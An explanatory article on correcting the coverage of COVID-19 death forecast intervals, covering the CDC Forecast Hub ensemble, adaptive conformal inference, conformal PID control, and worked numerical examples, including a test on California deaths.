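The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, teams forecast each state's reported deaths for each of the next four weeks, giving 23 quantiles at levels from 0.01 to 0.99. By May 2022, the Hub had collected over 92 million individual predictions of cases, hospitalisations and deaths from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

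The Hub combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble, separately at each quantile level, and the CDC used it in official communications. The ensemble was initially an average, but a single extreme forecast can badly skew an average, so the Hub switched to the median in July 2020. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the average occasionally failed badly.

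From November 2021 until death forecasts ended in March 2023, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. Ray and colleagues found that such weights improved the ensemble's death forecasts in nearly every week, but made its case forecasts worse on average between May 2021 and March 2022. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The ensemble gave it more weight just as its forecasts deteriorated, a risk with any correction that learns from past errors.

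### Where the ensemble's intervals failed

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows some of these models. The relative score is a model's weighted interval score divided by that of a baseline centred on the latest weekly count, adjusted for forecasts that some models skipped.

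| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 47% | 86% | 0.64 |
| IHME-SEIR | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble had the best score, and its coverage was close to the intended level for both intervals. Even so, 10% of outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals, twice the intended 5%.

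These figures pool forecasts from one to four weeks ahead. For most models, coverage hardly changed over those horizons, although the four-week forecasts had about 76% more error. The intervals must therefore have widened roughly in line with the errors.

Pooling also hides the ensemble's failures during waves of infection. Its forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% but were very wide. Both the bias and the low coverage were generally worse at four weeks than at one. Cramer and colleagues chose these waves afterwards, partly because they were severe, so below-average coverage is to be expected, but hospitals need the forecasts most during such waves.

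### Moving the offset

Let f_t be the original forecast of the τ-quantile for week t, q_t the offset and y_t the outcome. The corrected forecast is f_t + q_t, and after each outcome the offset changes to

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(τ − 1{y_t ≤ f_t + q_t}),

where η is the step size. This is the gradient update from the electricity forecasts with a constant as the only predictor. If f_t is always zero, q_t is itself the forecast and the condition in braces becomes y_t ≤ q_t.

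For the 0.9-quantile with a step size of 20, the offset rises by 18 when deaths exceed the corrected forecast and falls by 2 when they don't.

| Week | Original forecast | Offset | Corrected forecast | Deaths | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 130 | 18 |
| 2 | 120 | 18 | 138 | 150 | 36 |
| 3 | 150 | 36 | 186 | 170 | 34 |
| 4 | 170 | 34 | 204 | 190 | 32 |
| 5 | 180 | 32 | 212 | 160 | 30 |

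Deaths stayed below the original forecast in only one of the five weeks, but below the corrected forecast in three.

### Why the average coverage converges

Add up the changes in the offset over T weeks. On the left, everything cancels except the last offset and the first:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η Σ (τ − 1{y_t ≤ f_t + q_t}) = ηT(τ − C),

where C is the share of weeks in which the outcome was at or below the corrected forecast. Rearranging gives

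C − τ = (q_1 − q_{T+1})/(ηT).

In the example, the difference is (0 − 30)/(20 × 5) = −0.3, which matches the coverage being 60% instead of 90%. The difference approaches zero as T grows if the offset stays bounded.

The offset stays bounded if the original forecast's errors never exceed some number b in either direction. Once the offset is above b, every outcome falls below the corrected forecast, so the next update lowers the offset. It therefore can't go more than one step beyond b or −b. If the offset starts at zero, the coverage differs from τ by at most (b + η)/(ηT). Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, prove this bound and point out that the forecaster doesn't need to know b.

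The proof makes no assumption about probabilities, so it holds even for a series designed to defeat the forecaster. However, the bound can be weak for short series. With errors of up to 500 deaths and a step size of 20, it allows coverage to differ from its target by 26 percentage points after 100 weeks. A step size of 100 reduces this to 6 points, but then a single miss raises the 0.9-quantile by 90 deaths.

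With an enormous step size, the offset would be far above any possible outcome in about nine weeks out of ten. Coverage would be almost exactly 90%, but the forecasts would be as useless as those of the earlier forecaster who issued plus or minus infinity at random.

### Adaptive conformal inference

This way of correcting coverage comes from conformal prediction. In the basic method, the forecaster calculates a score for each past forecast, such as its absolute error, and finds the 0.9-quantile of these scores. The 90% interval for the next outcome contains every value whose score would be no higher than this quantile. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. The interval then has about 90% coverage, even if the underlying model is poor.

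Weekly deaths in a pandemic are not exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the level at which they take the quantile of the scores. If α is the intended share of misses, 0.1 in this case, the next interval uses the quantile at level 1 − α_{t+1}, where

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

γ is the step size and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 0.005. Starting from 0.1, a miss lowers α_t to 0.0955, so the next interval uses the 0.9045-quantile of the scores.

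When α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite, which guarantees a hit and pushes α_t back up. When α_t exceeds one, the interval is empty, which guarantees a miss and pushes α_t back down. So α_t stays bounded even if the forecast errors don't, and the same summation proves that average coverage converges. But with γ = 0.005, the guarantee is only that average coverage is within 181/T of the target, and this bound takes 1,810 observations, or nearly 35 years of weekly data, to fall to ten percentage points. With γ = 0.1 it takes only 100 observations, but two misses in a row starting from α_t = 0.1 push α_t to −0.08, and the next eight intervals are infinite.

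Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, using forecasts from a GARCH model that they refitted to recent data. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected by chance. For this result, they divided each error by the predicted variance. Without that step, coverage varied much more because the errors rose and fell with market turbulence. The correction works best when the original forecast accounts for most of the change.

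They also reconstructed the 2020 US election night, when *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to forecast county vote totals. They ordered the counties from east to west by time zone. The fixed method's coverage fell when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

### Adding memory and a forecast of the error

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that adaptive conformal inference is the offset formula applied to the ranks of the scores. They apply the formula to the scores themselves, which avoids infinite intervals after a few misses, and add two terms. Their method, conformal PID control, is named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that engineers use in controllers such as thermostats.

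Write m_t for τ − 1{y_t ≤ f_t + q_t}, the correction signal in week t, and M_t for the sum of these signals up to week t. The full method is

q_{t+1} = g_{t+1} + ηm_t + r_t(M_t).

The proportional term, ηm_t, responds to the latest outcome. If g_{t+1} is the previous offset and r_t is zero, the method reduces to the original formula.

The integral term, r_t(M_t), responds to the whole record. M_t is the number of misses so far minus the expected number. Angelopoulos and colleagues use

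r_t(M) = K tan(M ln t/(tC)),

where K and C are constants. With K = 100 and C = 0.5, after 100 weeks, five excess misses add 50 deaths to the forecast, ten add 132 and 15 add 522. Beyond 17, the formula makes the forecast infinite. The next outcome must then fall below it, so the number of excess misses can't keep growing in proportion to time. This makes average coverage converge even if the errors have no limit, but only because the forecast may become infinite.

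The remaining term, g_{t+1}, is a forecast of the offset that will be needed, made by a separate model called a scorecaster. It replaces the derivative term, which in an ordinary controller responds to how fast the error is changing. The coverage guarantee holds even if the scorecaster is useless, as long as its forecasts stay within the range allowed for the errors. But a useless scorecaster adds noise, which makes the intervals wider and less stable.

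A good scorecaster can help a lot when the errors follow a pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to between 0 and 1, with a neural network that they retrained only once a day. Both adaptive conformal inference and the full method had coverage of about 90%. The median interval was 0.18 wide with the full method and 0.43 with adaptive conformal inference, which also produced infinite intervals at least a tenth of the time. The scorecaster could learn the daily pattern in the errors, but a better original forecast would have left it less to correct.

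### The test on California's deaths

Angelopoulos and colleagues corrected the Hub ensemble's 80% intervals for COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead, adjusting the upper and lower ends separately. Their scorecaster was a quantile regression on the three latest values of the forecast errors, case counts and death counts from all 50 states. Because this gave about 450 predictors, they added a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The table shows the results for California from late 2020 to late 2022, with widths in deaths per week.

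| | Ensemble | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width | 625 | 858 |
| Median width | 512 | 688 |
| Width exceeded by a tenth of intervals | 1,120 | 1,470 |

Over the whole period, the ensemble's coverage was closer to the intended 80% than that of the corrected intervals, which were 37% wider. The correction helped in the winter wave of 2020–21. In one ten-week stretch, the ensemble's intervals missed eight outcomes and the corrected intervals missed three. Most states had this wave at about the same time, but many of the models in the ensemble treated each state separately, so errors in other states helped the scorecaster predict the error in California.

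Angelopoulos and colleagues report coverage and width but not the interval score, so it is unclear which forecast was better overall. The score for an 80% interval is its width plus a penalty of ten points for every death by which the outcome lies outside it. The corrected intervals were 233 deaths wider on average, so the average distance outside had to fall by more than 23 deaths a week to compensate, or some 2,300 deaths over about 100 weeks. If the whole gain came from the five fewer misses in the winter, the ensemble's intervals would have had to miss by about 470 deaths in each of those weeks.

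They report similar improvements for other states and show the results for New York and Texas. However, they don't test the simple offset on the death forecasts, so the scorecaster's contribution is unknown. They also chose the constants by rules of thumb. The test would be too favourable if it used revised death counts, because, as Ray and colleagues stress, a method fitted to revised data can have a substantial advantage over one that had to work in real time.

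### When the outcome arrives late

Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, and they leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. But a four-week-ahead forecast is made before the outcomes of the previous three are known. If the five forecasts in the earlier example had been made four weeks ahead, the offset would have stayed at zero for the first four weeks, and deaths would have exceeded the forecast in all four. Those misses would then have raised the offset to 72 by week 8, even though deaths were already falling in week 5.

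The summation still works with a fixed delay, because every outcome eventually changes the offset once. The offset can exceed the largest error by up to four steps instead of one, so the bound becomes (b + 4η)/(ηT). With errors of up to 500 deaths, a step size of 100 and 100 weeks, it rises from 6 to 9 percentage points. The more serious problem is that the correction for a rising wave may arrive after the wave has passed. A scorecaster can reduce the delay by using reported cases, which usually rise before deaths.

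### Coverage in particular periods and conditions

Even without a delay, the guarantee applies only to long-run average coverage. Over two years of weekly forecasts, an 80% interval should miss about 21 outcomes, and all of them could fall in a single wave without violating the guarantee.

The integral term can even contribute to this problem. After a long period with too few misses, it does not correct for a cluster of them, because the total is still on target. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw coverage swing more widely towards the end of a long series of Google share prices and attribute this partly to that effect. They suggest counting only recent misses, or only those from similar conditions.

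Others have tried to choose the step size automatically. In 2023, for example, Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed a method with a guarantee for shorter periods as well as the whole series. In each period, the method's pinball loss can exceed that of the best fixed offset for that period by only a limited amount. This rules out a long stretch of poor forecasts when a fixed offset would have worked, but it doesn't ensure the right coverage in every wave.

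Bastani and colleagues (2022) instead aim for the right coverage within groups of observations. The simplest way is to keep a separate offset for each group, such as weeks in which reported cases have been rising and weeks in which they have been falling. The summation then applies to each group separately. The forecaster has to know the group when issuing the forecast, so "the week before a peak" would not work as a group.

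For overlapping groups, the forecaster can use the gradient update with predictors. Summing it over time gives

Σ z_t(τ − 1{y_t ≤ f_t + z_t′β_t}) = (β_{T+1} − β_1)/η,

where z_t contains the predictors and β_t their coefficients. If one predictor is 1 in weeks of rising cases and 0 otherwise, its row of the equation contains only those weeks. Their average coverage therefore approaches τ as they accumulate, provided that the coefficients stay bounded, which is harder to ensure with several predictors than with one offset.

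Each group also has fewer observations, so its coverage guarantee is weaker. With errors of up to 500 deaths and a step size of 100, a single offset over all 100 weeks guarantees coverage to within 6 percentage points of the target, while a separate offset for 20 weeks of rising cases guarantees it only to within 30.
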